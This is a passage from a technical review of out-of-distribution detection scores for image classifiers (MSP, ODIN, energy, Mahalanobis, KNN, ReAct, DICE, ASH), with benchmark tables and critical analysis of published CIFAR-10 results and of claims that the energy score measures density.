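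Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for about 78,000 updates, with a weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve. If weight decay covers the last layer, the formula predicts that the sums shrink to less than a hundred-millionth of their starting values. The mean logit should then be close to zero for every image. This applies equally to a DenseNet and a wide residual network, because the reasoning concerns only the last layer.

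A, B and C all have a mean logit of zero. At T = 1000, the energy scores of A and B are 1098.624 and 1098.616. A still ranks higher because its logits have a larger variance, but the margin has fallen from 2.0 to 0.008. In a real network, a difference of 0.01 between the mean logits of two images would be enough to reverse the order.

The argument may not hold after training with outliers, because the training objective may include terms whose gradients don't sum to zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that a large T widens the gap in energy between familiar and OOD images after such training.

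### Three scores that should rank images almost alike

If the mean logit is nearly zero, ODIN at high temperature without the perturbation ranks images almost exactly by their maximum logit. The energy score at T = 1 also ranks them nearly by maximum logit whenever the network is confident. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) similarly attributes ODIN's success to returning the softmax score to the logits, and says this success led others to use the maximum logit directly.

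The connection also covers LogitGap, a newer score that Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In its basic form, LogitGap is U₁, the average logit gap from the analysis of ODIN. Liang and colleagues proved in the ODIN paper that the softmax ranking approaches the ranking by U₁ as temperature rises. Any advantage LogitGap has over a softmax score must therefore eventually disappear, although Liang, Hou and colleagues argue that it grows with temperature. They also observed that familiar and OOD images often have similar mean logits, but their evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so it doesn't directly test the argument about the last layer.

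Wang and colleagues' results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 provide a better test. These are AUROC values in percent, averaged over five runs:

| OOD set | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.7 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| Textures | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 83.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 95.5 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 95.0 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 94.9 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| iSUN | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
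| Places365 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Average | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 92.2 |

(The paper gives ODIN's average as 90.88%, but this repeats its Places365 result. The six results average 92.2%.)

The AUROCs of the maximum logit and the energy score differ by at most 0.2 points on any set. Equal AUROCs don't prove that two scores rank each image alike, but nearly identical rankings would produce such close matches on all six sets. ODIN is close to both scores on the shrunken photographs but 8 points lower on textures. This version of ODIN includes the perturbation, which Wang and colleagues describe as sensitive to tuning, so its results don't test the prediction for temperature alone. On Liu and colleagues' wide residual network, ODIN and the energy score were also close, with average FPR95 of 35.7% and 33.0%.

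The energy score and the maximum logit should agree less when the probabilities are less concentrated, because the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP. This excess is largest for uncertain images, so it raises the scores of the images that MSP would reject. Wang and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and so teaches the network to spread its probability across classes. For this network, average AUROC was 87.8% with MSP, 86.6% with the maximum logit and 83.5% with the energy score.

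The ranking of the scores also varies between networks trained in other ways. In the tests in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, MSP was best on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer. The maximum logit came second on the first two networks, as expected of a score that neither adds nor subtracts the other logits.

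Any score based on how high the logits are has another weakness. According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes receive higher logits than others even when the evidence for a particular image is no stronger. The energy score therefore partly reflects which class the network chose. To correct for this, *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on familiar images before computing the energy.

### Does the energy score measure density?

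Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The density p(x) is high for pictures that the source of the training images is likely to produce. If the claim were true, a low energy score would mean that the picture is improbable under that source, which is much closer to the definition of OOD than low confidence is. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the claim and states the formula behind it:

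$$p(x) = \frac{e^{S_E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{S_E(x)}\,dx$$

Since Z is the same for every picture, ranking by S_E is the same as ranking by this p(x). Color values are bounded, so Z is finite, and dividing e^(S_E) by Z gives a density over pictures. Any bounded score, even a useless one, can be turned into a density this way. The claim therefore depends on whether training makes this density match that of the training images.

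Cross-entropy training can't ensure this. Adding any amount c(x) to all the logits of picture x raises its energy score by c(x), but the loss doesn't change because the softmax cancels c(x). For example, subtracting 2.5 from every logit of A lowers its energy score to 3.502, below B's, without changing the classifier's output. In the extreme case, the logits could be the logarithms of the class probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* proves that the softmax gives the same result from these logarithms as from the original logits. The exponentials of the logarithms sum to 1, so the energy score would be zero for every picture.

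*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had earlier treated a classifier's logits as an unnormalized density and pointed out this freedom. It proposed a model called JEM that uses the freedom to represent the density of inputs as well as the labels. Liu and colleagues avoid JEM's training objective because it is difficult and unstable to optimize, but without that objective the energy is not tied to a density.

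In practice, weight decay removes most of the freedom by holding the mean logit near zero, but this doesn't produce a density either. Since log p_i = z_i − S_E, averaging over the classes when the mean logit is zero gives

$$S_E(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i$$

For A, the three logarithms are −0.0025, −6.0025 and −12.0025, and their average is −6.0025. The energy score then depends only on the class probabilities. Unlike MSP, it uses the probabilities of the classes the network did not predict, and it is high when those probabilities are extremely small. Li and colleagues' objection to MSP applies here too, because the score still measures the classifier's confidence about the label.

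### A defense with Gaussian classes

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out a case in which the energy does match the density. The second author, Yixuan Li, also co-wrote the energy-score paper. They assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_i, that all classes share a covariance matrix Σ and that all are equally common. The logits

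$$f_i(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_i)$$

then give the correct class probabilities, and their energy score equals the logarithm of the density plus a constant.

Multiplying out the square produces a term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x that is the same for every class. Dropping it gives logits f′ with the same class probabilities, and an ordinary linear layer can compute them. The energy score of f′ no longer follows the density. With two classes on a line, means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the results are:

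| Input | Energy score with f | Energy score with f′ | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, the center of a class | 0.0 | 2.0 | 99.97% |
| x = 10, far from both classes | −32.0 | 18.0 | almost 100% |

Although f and f′ both classify this data perfectly, the f logits correctly give the distant point a far lower score than the center of a class, while the f′ logits give it a much higher one.

Morteza and Li therefore proposed GEM, which fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors and computes the energy from an input's distances to those Gaussians. If its Gaussian assumptions hold, GEM provably follows the density of the features, though not of the images. On a 40-layer wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, GEM had a worse FPR95 than the ordinary energy score (37.2% compared with 33.0%) but a better AUROC (93.2% compared with 91.9%). On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was clearly better, at 57.0%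 compared with 73.6%. The ordinary score can evidently do well on CIFAR-10 without GEM's alignment with the feature density.

### Would the true density help?

Even a perfect estimate of the density of familiar images, p(x), might be a poor detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that ranking images by p(x) is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from uniform noise. If the noise has density 1 everywhere and is λ times as common as familiar images, that classifier's output is p(x)/(p(x) + λ), which rises whenever p(x) rises. A network can learn to separate photographs from noise without learning much about how one kind of photograph differs from another.

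Their experiments support this argument. Two generative models, which learn to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images, perfectly separated those images from uniform noise. But their AUROC on house numbers was only 7.1% and 21.0%, so they usually rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. A classifier trained against noise reached 71.2% on house numbers but did worse than chance on most other sets. These models only approximate the true density, so the experiments can't show how a perfect model would do.

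Liu and colleagues' comparison is also evidence against density as the explanation for their results. On pictures of house numbers, the density estimated by JEM had an AUROC of 67%, while the energy score of an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 91%. They acknowledge that densities from generative models are unreliable for OOD detection, yet present alignment with density as an advantage of the energy score. The evidence supports using the energy score to measure how strongly a classifier responds to a picture, but not to estimate how probable the picture is.

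### Fine-tuning with outlier images

Liu and colleagues also used energy to change the network itself. They fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and a large collection of auxiliary outliers, with a loss that adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \text{mean}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \text{mean}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

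This term has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss. The paper's main text lists margins from −3 to −7 for m_in and from −15 to −27 for m_out, while its appendix gives −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out on CIFAR-10. Only the appendix values fit the formula, because familiar images should have lower energy than outliers. With these values, the loss penalizes familiar images with an energy score below 23 and outliers with a score above 5.

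On a wide residual network, fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 33.01% to 3.32%, and the classifier's test error fell slightly, from 5.16% to 4.87%. The 33.01% figure comes from an unchanged classifier that has seen no OOD images. Fine-tuning requires new weights and a large supply of outliers, so the two FPR95 figures describe different methods.

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal energy score under this loss rises with the probability that an image comes from the familiar set rather than from the training outliers. With the margins above, the score is 5 + 18p, where p is that probability. Even after fine-tuning, then, the score isn't the density of familiar images. The proof relies on being able to set an image's energy by adding a constant to all its logits, which doesn't affect its class probabilities. This same property undermines the density claim.

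The result therefore depends on the choice of outliers. Liu and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and removed the CIFAR pictures. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' published network on CIFAR-100 and found an FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 62.9% for an ordinary classifier with MSP. When they fine-tuned their own WRN-40-2 with outliers from OpenImages, a collection of larger photographs, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 65.6%, slightly worse than the 60.4% for MSP without fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning cut FPR95 on house numbers from 47.9% to 10.4%.

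## Energy, ODIN and the baseline on one wide residual network

Liu and colleagues also compared the energy score, without fine-tuning, with MSP and ODIN on one wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over six OOD sets, FPR95 was 51.04% with MSP, 35.71% with ODIN and 33.01% with the energy score. AUROC differed much less, at 90.90%, 91.09% and 91.88% respectively. The abstract highlights the 18-point drop in FPR95 from MSP to energy, but energy's lead over ODIN is only 2.7 points and comes entirely from two of the six sets.

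### The network and the settings

The paper calls the network "WideResNet" without giving its depth or width, but it is almost certainly a WRN-40-2. Liu and colleagues took their training setup from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), a paper on fine-tuning classifiers with outlier images. Their official code also builds on that project's code, according to *energy ood* (Liu, Wang and colleagues). Hendrycks and colleagues used a WRN-40-2 with a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.16%, the same as in the 2020 comparison. With MSP, their AUROC was 88.4% on Textures, 91.8% on SVHN and 87.8% on Places365, compared with 88.5%, 91.9% and 88.2% in 2020. Separately trained copies would rarely agree so closely, so both papers probably used the same weights.

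Their FPR95 figures aren't comparable, however, because Hendrycks and colleagues use the reversed definition, with OOD images as positive. For MSP on Textures, they report 42.8%, while Liu and colleagues report 59.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD image for every five in-distribution images. Liu and colleagues followed their procedure of averaging over ten random batches, which implies about 2,000 OOD images per batch alongside the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At an FPR95 near 35%, random sampling gives a single batch a standard error of about 1.1 points, and averaging ten batches reduces it. But the same network scored every batch, so averaging doesn't measure how much the results would change with another training run.

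The paper gives neither T nor ε for ODIN. *DICE* and *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) both used T = 1000 and ε = 0.004 on CIFAR-10, and the latter attributes this ε to the ODIN paper. In their own search, Liang and colleagues never chose a value above 0.0016 on CIFAR-10. If the later papers applied 0.004 to normalized inputs, that would be about 0.001 in the original unit, within the range of the 2018 settings. Without ε, it is hard to tell whether 35.71% is close to the best ODIN could do on this network.

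### The six image sets

| OOD set | MSP, FPR95 | ODIN, FPR95 | Energy, FPR95 | MSP, AUROC | ODIN, AUROC | Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 49.12 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 84.97 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 33.55 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 91.96 | 90.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 57.40 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 84.49 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 15.52 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 97.04 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 52.15 | 26.62 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.57 | 94.24 |
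| iSUN | 56.03 | 32.05 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 93.50 | 92.62 |
| Average | 51.04 | 35.71 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.09 | 91.88 |
| Average without Places365 | 49.35 | 31.37 | 31.58 | 91.45 | 92.41 | 92.28 |

(All values are percentages. The last row is computed from the rows above it.)

ODIN has a lower FPR95 than energy on four of the six sets, but by small margins: 3.67 points on Textures, 2.04 on SVHN, 1.63 on iSUN and 0.96 on shrunken LSUN, or 8.30 in total. Energy has a lower FPR95 by 17.26 points on Places365 and 7.26 on cropped LSUN, or 24.52 in total. The difference of 16.22 points, divided by six, gives energy's 2.70-point lead in the average.

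Removing Places365 reverses the order. ODIN then averages 31.37% and energy 31.58%, and ODIN is also slightly ahead in AUROC. These gaps are too small to favor either score, but the published ranking depends on including this one scene dataset.

ODIN probably did worse than energy on Places365 mostly because of its perturbation. With ε = 0, ODIN should rank images much as energy does, so it should have scored fairly close to energy's 40% instead of 57%. Tuning ε separately for each OOD set, as in 2018, would probably have selected ε = 0. The 57% therefore suggests that Liu and colleagues used one fixed ε or tuned it on other images. If ODIN had matched energy on Places365 and cropped LSUN, with its other results unchanged, its average would have been 31.6%, lower than energy's.

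That hypothetical figure assumes separate tuning for each OOD set. With a fixed setting, the perturbation worsens detection on Places365, where ODIN's AUROC was nearly 4 points below that of MSP.

The test sets divided the same way when Liu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. ODIN had the lower FPR95 on Textures, SVHN, shrunken LSUN and iSUN, and energy had the lower one on Places365 and cropped LSUN. Energy's average FPR95 was 73.60%, compared with 74.64% for ODIN and 80.41% for MSP. This time the order of energy and ODIN depended on cropped LSUN, where energy had 35.32% and ODIN 55.55%. Without that set, ODIN's average would have been 2.8 points lower than energy's.

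### How FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

On Textures, energy has a better FPR95 than MSP (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). The same happens on SVHN. The two measures can give opposite results because FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass one threshold, while AUROC also depends on how high those images rank.

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar and 10 OOD images. With one score, six OOD images pass the threshold, so FPR95 is 60%. Each of the six outscores 4 familiar images, and the other four OOD images outscore none. Of the 200 pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, 6 × 4 = 24 are therefore in the wrong order, and AUROC is 88%. With another score, only five OOD images pass, but each outscores 6 familiar images, while the other five again outscore none. FPR95 improves to 50%, but the number of wrong pairs rises to 30 and AUROC falls to 85%.

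Bell curves of different widths have the same effect. In this example, familiar images have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. OOD images have a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7 under the narrow score, and a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1 under the wide score.

| | Narrow score | Wide score |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images accepted along with 95% of familiar ones (FPR95) | 58% | 52% |
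| OOD images accepted along with 80% of familiar ones | 17% | 25% |
| AUROC | 89% | 86% |

The wide score gives OOD images a slightly lower mean, which helps at the lenient 95% threshold. It also gives them a longer upper tail, and the images in that tail still pass a stricter threshold. The two ROC curves cross where the detector accepts about 91% of familiar images.

The published figures for Textures imply a similar pattern. One minus AUROC is the average share of familiar images that an OOD image outscores. A rejected texture can outscore at most 5% of them, so accepted textures must account for most of this average. From this, the average accepted texture outscores between 16% and 19% of familiar images under MSP, and between 24% and 28% under energy. Energy accepts fewer textures but ranks those it accepts higher on average. A texture that strongly triggers the features of one class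 could have larger logits than most CIFAR-10 photographs, which would produce such a tail of high scores.

On these textures, an operator who can reject at most 5% of familiar pictures would therefore do better with energy, while one who can send a fifth of them to a person might do better with MSP.

On the third measure, AUPR with familiar images as positive, MSP has the highest average at 97.92%, followed by energy at 97.83% and ODIN at 97.62%. The differences look small partly because there are five familiar images for every OOD one, so even an uninformative score would get about 83%.

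### What the 18-point reduction establishes

The drop in FPR95 from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy, which the abstract gives as 18.03%, is 18.03 percentage points, or about 35% of the OOD images that MSP accepted. Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on all six sets, by between 6.5 points on Textures and 24.6 on shrunken LSUN, so this result doesn't depend on any single set, unlike energy's lead over ODIN. For this network and the 95% threshold, it is good evidence that MSP discards useful information in the logits.

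Energy also beat MSP on all six sets when Liu and colleagues trained a network on SVHN house numbers. The average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%. The average reduction was smaller for the CIFAR-100 network, at 6.8 points, and energy had a slightly higher FPR95 than MSP on SVHN.

But ODIN had already achieved most of this improvement on CIFAR-10, lowering MSP's average by 15.33 points, or 85% of energy's 18.03-point reduction. Energy's AUROC was only 1 point higher than MSP's, and a score based on distances between feature vectors had a higher AUROC than all three, at 93.27%.

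The choice of network also matters for the comparison with ODIN. On shrunken LSUN, ODIN cut MSP's FPR95 by 49% on this WRN-40-2, by 50% on the 2018 WRN-28-10 and by 89% on the 2018 DenseNet. The tables in the 2020 paper cover only wide residual networks, where ODIN had gained less. Energy's small lead over ODIN on these networks is not evidence that it would match the 3.8% FPR95 that ODIN reached on the DenseNet.

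None of the six sets is a near-OOD set like CIFAR-100. In a separate comparison with generative models, the energy score had an AUROC of 87% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues report 87.9% for MSP on what is probably the same network. Energy's advantage over MSP apparently disappears when the OOD images closely resemble the in-distribution ones.

### Five more training runs

Liu and colleagues' results give no intervals over training runs. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, offer a rough idea of how wide those might be. They trained WRN-40-2 networks on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with five random seeds and tested each score on 5,000 familiar and 1,000 OOD images. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent, with the spread between runs in parentheses:

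| OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.2 (5.6) | 90.3 (2.1) | 82.8 (10.5) |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 90.3 (1.4) | 93.8 (0.7) | 92.0 (2.8) |
| LSUN, shrunk | 93.3 (0.9) | 97.5 (0.9) | 96.2 (1.2) |
| iSUN | 92.0 (1.3) | 96.6 (0.7) | 94.9 (1.9) |

The scores rank in the same order as in 2020 on all three datasets that the two tests share. ODIN ranks first on each, while energy beats MSP on shrunken LSUN and iSUN but not on SVHN. However, ODIN had a considerable advantage. Choi and colleagues wanted an upper bound on its performance, so they tried 44 combinations of T and ε on the test images and reported the best result.

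The spread across five runs on SVHN is larger than any difference between scores in the 2020 averages. With OOD images as the positive class, MSP had a mean FPR95 of 43.4% with a spread of 23.3 points, and energy had a mean of 59.7% with a spread of 22.7 points. Choi and colleagues label these spreads as standard errors, but they are more likely standard deviations, because standard errors this large over five runs would require some networks near 0% and others near 100%.

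These spreads describe each score separately. Two scores computed from the same network are both affected by how its training happened to turn out, so the difference between them may vary less than either one. We can't check this from Choi and colleagues' table, because its rows may not all come from the same five networks. The maximum logit should rank images much as energy does, but its AUROC on SVHN was 88.5% with a spread of only 2.4 points, while energy's was 82.8% with a spread of 10.5 points. That would be surprising if both rows described the same networks.

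A 2.7-point lead in FPR95 from a single network is weak evidence that energy beats ODIN on WRN-40-2 networks in general. Energy's 18-point lead over MSP is more reliable on scene photographs than on house numbers, because results on the photographs varied less between runs. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, Choi and colleagues found almost no difference in AUROC: 86.8% for MSP, 87.0% for ODIN and 86.2% for energy.

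### The practical case for energy

If energy and ODIN perform about equally well, energy is more convenient because it needs only one forward pass and no gradient. A system that stores only the logits can still compute the energy score later. With T fixed at 1, the operator sets only the threshold, so Liu and colleagues call the score "parameter-free".

ODIN also needs a value for ε. An operator with a representative sample of the expected OOD images can use it to choose ε, and may get a lower FPR95 than with energy. Without such a sample, the operator has no direct way to tell whether ODIN will do better than energy on the new images, as it did by 4 points on the textures, or worse, as it did by 17 points on Places365.

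## Scores computed from a network's internal features

MSP and the energy score depend only on the logits, which contain less information than the feature vector. In the DenseNet-BC used for CIFAR-10, the last layer turns 342 features into ten logits. The feature vector can therefore change in at least 332 independent directions without changing any logit, and neither score can detect an OOD image that is unusual only in those directions. Some later methods measure how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images. Others edit the features or the last layer's weights and then compute the energy score as usual.

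### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues proposed a score in 2018 that measures how far a feature vector h lies from the nearest class average. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class c. The result is the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. This matrix describes how the features vary within a class.
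3. For a new picture, compute the squared distance from h to each class mean, weighted by the inverse of Σ. The score is the negative of the smallest distance:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The weighting makes a deviation count for more in features that vary little among familiar images. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within each class. A picture 2 units from the nearest mean in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 4, while a picture only 0.5 units away in the second feature alone has a squared distance of 25.

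The method needs labeled training images to compute the class means, but afterward it stores only ten means and one matrix. For 342 features, the matrix has 58,653 distinct entries. *Igeood* (2022) explains that the matrix often lacks full rank and so has no inverse, in which case a pseudo-inverse is used.

Lee and colleagues' full algorithm first shifts the pixels slightly, much as ODIN does, to bring the image closer to its nearest class. It then computes a distance at every layer of the network, and the final score is a weighted sum over the layers. According to *Igeood*, a logistic regression learns the weights from a mixture of familiar and OOD images, so the algorithm needs examples of the OOD images it is meant to detect.

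### Why textures are easy and scenes are hard

Liu and colleagues included the Mahalanobis score in their 2020 comparison, using only the features of the second-to-last layer. These are the results on their wide residual network, in percent:

| OOD set | Energy, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.59 | 12.89 | 97.62 |
| Textures | 52.79 | 15.00 | 97.33 |
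| LSUN, cropped | 8.26 | 39.22 | 94.15 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 27.58 | 42.62 | 93.23 |
| iSUN | 33.68 | 44.18 | 92.66 |
| Places365 | 40.14 | 68.57 | 84.61 |
| Average | 33.01 | 37.08 | 93.27 |

The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 averages 37.08% but ranges from 12.89% to 68.57% across the OOD datasets. It is 38 percentage points lower than the energy score's on Textures but 28 points higher on Places365, where even MSP does better, at 59.48%.

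Like the Gaussian logits of Morteza and Li, the Mahalanobis formula contains a squared term, −hᵀΣ⁻¹h, that an ordinary linear layer leaves out. This term measures how unusual the features are in ways that don't matter for the label, which may explain why the score's strengths differ so much from those of the energy score. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, conclude that the score performs well because it uses this kind of information, which ODIN doesn't use. They also found that combining the Mahalanobis score with ODIN improved detection.

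Close-ups of woven cloth or house numbers differ from ordinary photographs in their colors, edges and repetition. Places365 scenes are ordinary photographs, with the same sky, grass and roads that appear behind the airplanes, deer and trucks in CIFAR-10, so their features may stay within the usual range even though no known object is present. The energy score instead responds to the absence of a known object, so it does better on scenes than on textures.

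Results from Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network are further evidence that the Mahalanobis score depends on something other than image content. With LSUN scenes as the OOD images, the score's FPR95 was 91.18% on the cropped versions and 21.23% on the shrunken ones. The energy score had the opposite pattern, with 35.32% on cropped images and 79.47% on shrunken ones. Both sets show the same kind of scene, so the difference must come largely from how the images were prepared. On the CIFAR-10 network, however, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 was about the same for both versions.

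Adding earlier layers to a Mahalanobis score can make it better at detecting digits but worse at detecting photographs from other datasets. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists results from the OpenOOD benchmark for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A Mahalanobis score that combines several layers had an AUROC of 99.2% on handwritten digits, 52.5% on Places365 and 61.3% on CIFAR-100. A score using only the last feature vector had AUROCs of 90.1%, 84.9% and 83.6% on the same datasets. Early layers respond to edges and colors, which distinguish digits from photographs but differ little between collections of photographs.

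### Distance to the nearest training images

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption and found that the feature vectors of each class did not follow a normal distribution. Their own score, KNN (for k nearest neighbors), makes no assumption about the shape of the classes:

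1. Divide the feature vector of every training image by its length, so that all the vectors have length 1, and store them.
2. Do the same for the new picture, which gives z = h/‖h‖.
3. Find the stored vector z₍ₖ₎ that is the k-th closest to z. The score is the negative of the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The method needs no labels, but it must store a feature vector for each training image. For 50,000 images with 342 features each, that takes about 68 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. A random sample may be enough, since 1% of the training images worked about as well as all of them in the paper's ImageNet tests.

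Dividing each feature vector by its length matters because familiar images tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a stored vector has length 10. A familiar image whose vector points in the same direction but has length 20 is 10 units away. An OOD image whose vector has length 5 and points 60 degrees to the side is only 8.7 units away, so the raw distance ranks them in the wrong order. After normalization, the distance is 0 for the familiar image and 1 for the OOD image. In an ablation on ImageNet, normalization lowered FPR95 by 61 points.

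KNN therefore discards the length of the feature vector, which the energy score uses. What remains is its direction.

Sun and colleagues also link the score to density. If the k-th neighbor of z lies at distance r, the estimated density of familiar feature vectors at z is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r^{\,m-1}}$$

where n is the number of training images, m is the number of features and c is a constant. A shorter distance means a higher density. They prove that thresholding the distance is equivalent to using the best possible detector built on this estimate, provided that OOD images are spread evenly outside the dense regions. The guarantee concerns the estimated density, which may be far from the true one. Their bound on the error contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which should be near zero. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, with k = 50 and n = 50,000, it is 0.99. The proof therefore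 says little about real networks unless the features occupy far fewer than 512 dimensions, and the case for KNN rests on its measured results.

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. These are the FPR95 values:

| OOD set | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.41% | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| Textures | 55.23% | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| iSUN | 27.52% | 6.02% | 24.68% |
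| LSUN, cropped | 10.19% | 67.73% | 18.50% |
| Places365 | 42.77% | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 38.02% | 37.94% | 29.15% |

Energy and Mahalanobis have almost the same average but fail on different images. The pattern for Textures and Places365 matches the one on the wide residual network. KNN falls between the other two on every set, but it has the lowest average because it never does as badly as Mahalanobis on scenes (83.50%) or energy on textures (55.23%).

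KNN also did well in OpenOOD's tests of ResNet-18, which include near-OOD images. Its AUROC averaged 92.2%, compared with 90.0% for energy, 89.8% for MSP and 87.9% for Mahalanobis. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, KNN reached 89.7% and energy 86.4%.

### What contrastive training contributes

For DenseNet-101 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of 12.16% with KNN+ and 35.88% with Mahalanobis, averaged over the same five OOD sets. KNN+ is the nearest-neighbor score, KNN, computed on a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the feature vectors of each class together. The Mahalanobis result comes from a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the two results differ in both the network and the score.

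In the same table, SSD+, which applies a Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features, had an FPR95 of 16.21%. Contrastive training so lowered the Mahalanobis figure by almost 20 points, and switching from Mahalanobis to nearest neighbors lowered it by another 4. On ResNet-18, contrastive training lowered KNN's average from 29.15% to 11.07%, but took 500 epochs instead of 100. Anyone who already has a trained classifier would need to retrain it to obtain these figures.

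Sun and colleagues give no DenseNet result for plain KNN, but *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) does. On a DenseNet-101 with ordinary training, KNN had an average FPR95 of 13.08% over six OOD sets. Over the five sets that Sun and colleagues used, the average is 14.0%, only 2 points above KNN+. On the ResNet-18 in *Catalyst*, KNN averaged 29.5% over those five sets, close to the earlier 29.15%.

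Contrastive training may add more than 2 points on a DenseNet, because Hassan and colleagues' DenseNet was better at detection to begin with. MSP had an FPR95 of 45.4% on it, compared with 50.0% on the earlier one. Plain KNN still had a clearly lower FPR95 than energy on this DenseNet, at 13.08% against 22.41%. Most of KNN's remaining errors were on scenes, with an FPR95 of 41.8% on Places365 compared with 1.5% on house numbers.

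### Editing features or weights before computing the energy

Unlike the distance scores, which replace the energy score, ReAct, DICE and ASH keep it but change the values used to compute it. These changes are meant to remove noise that raises the logits of OOD images.

*ReAct* (2021) limits each feature to a maximum value c:

$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

Clipping at c = 2 changes the features (0.5, 1, 6) to (0.5, 1, 2). The last layer then computes the logits from the clipped features. Clipping is meant to limit the effect of the few extremely large features that OOD images sometimes produce, which create high logits on their own. The threshold c is a percentile of the feature values of familiar images, so choosing the 90th percentile leaves 90% of those values unchanged.

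*DICE* removes weights from the last layer instead. It multiplies each weight by the average value of its feature on the training images, which gives the weight's average contribution to its class's logit. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the others to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a feature that averages 2 contributes 1.0, while a weight of 1 on a feature that averages 0.1 contributes only 0.1. The second weight has little effect on familiar images, but an OOD image that strongly activates the feature could raise the logit through it. *DICE* proves, under its assumptions, that removing such weights reduces the variance of the output for OOD images. The method needs only the mean of each feature from the training data.

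ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), works on one picture at a time. It sets most of the features to zero, keeping only those above a chosen percentile of that picture's own features. The version ASH-P stops there. ASH-B gives all surviving features the same value, and ASH-S enlarges them:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j \, e^{\,Q/Q_p}$$

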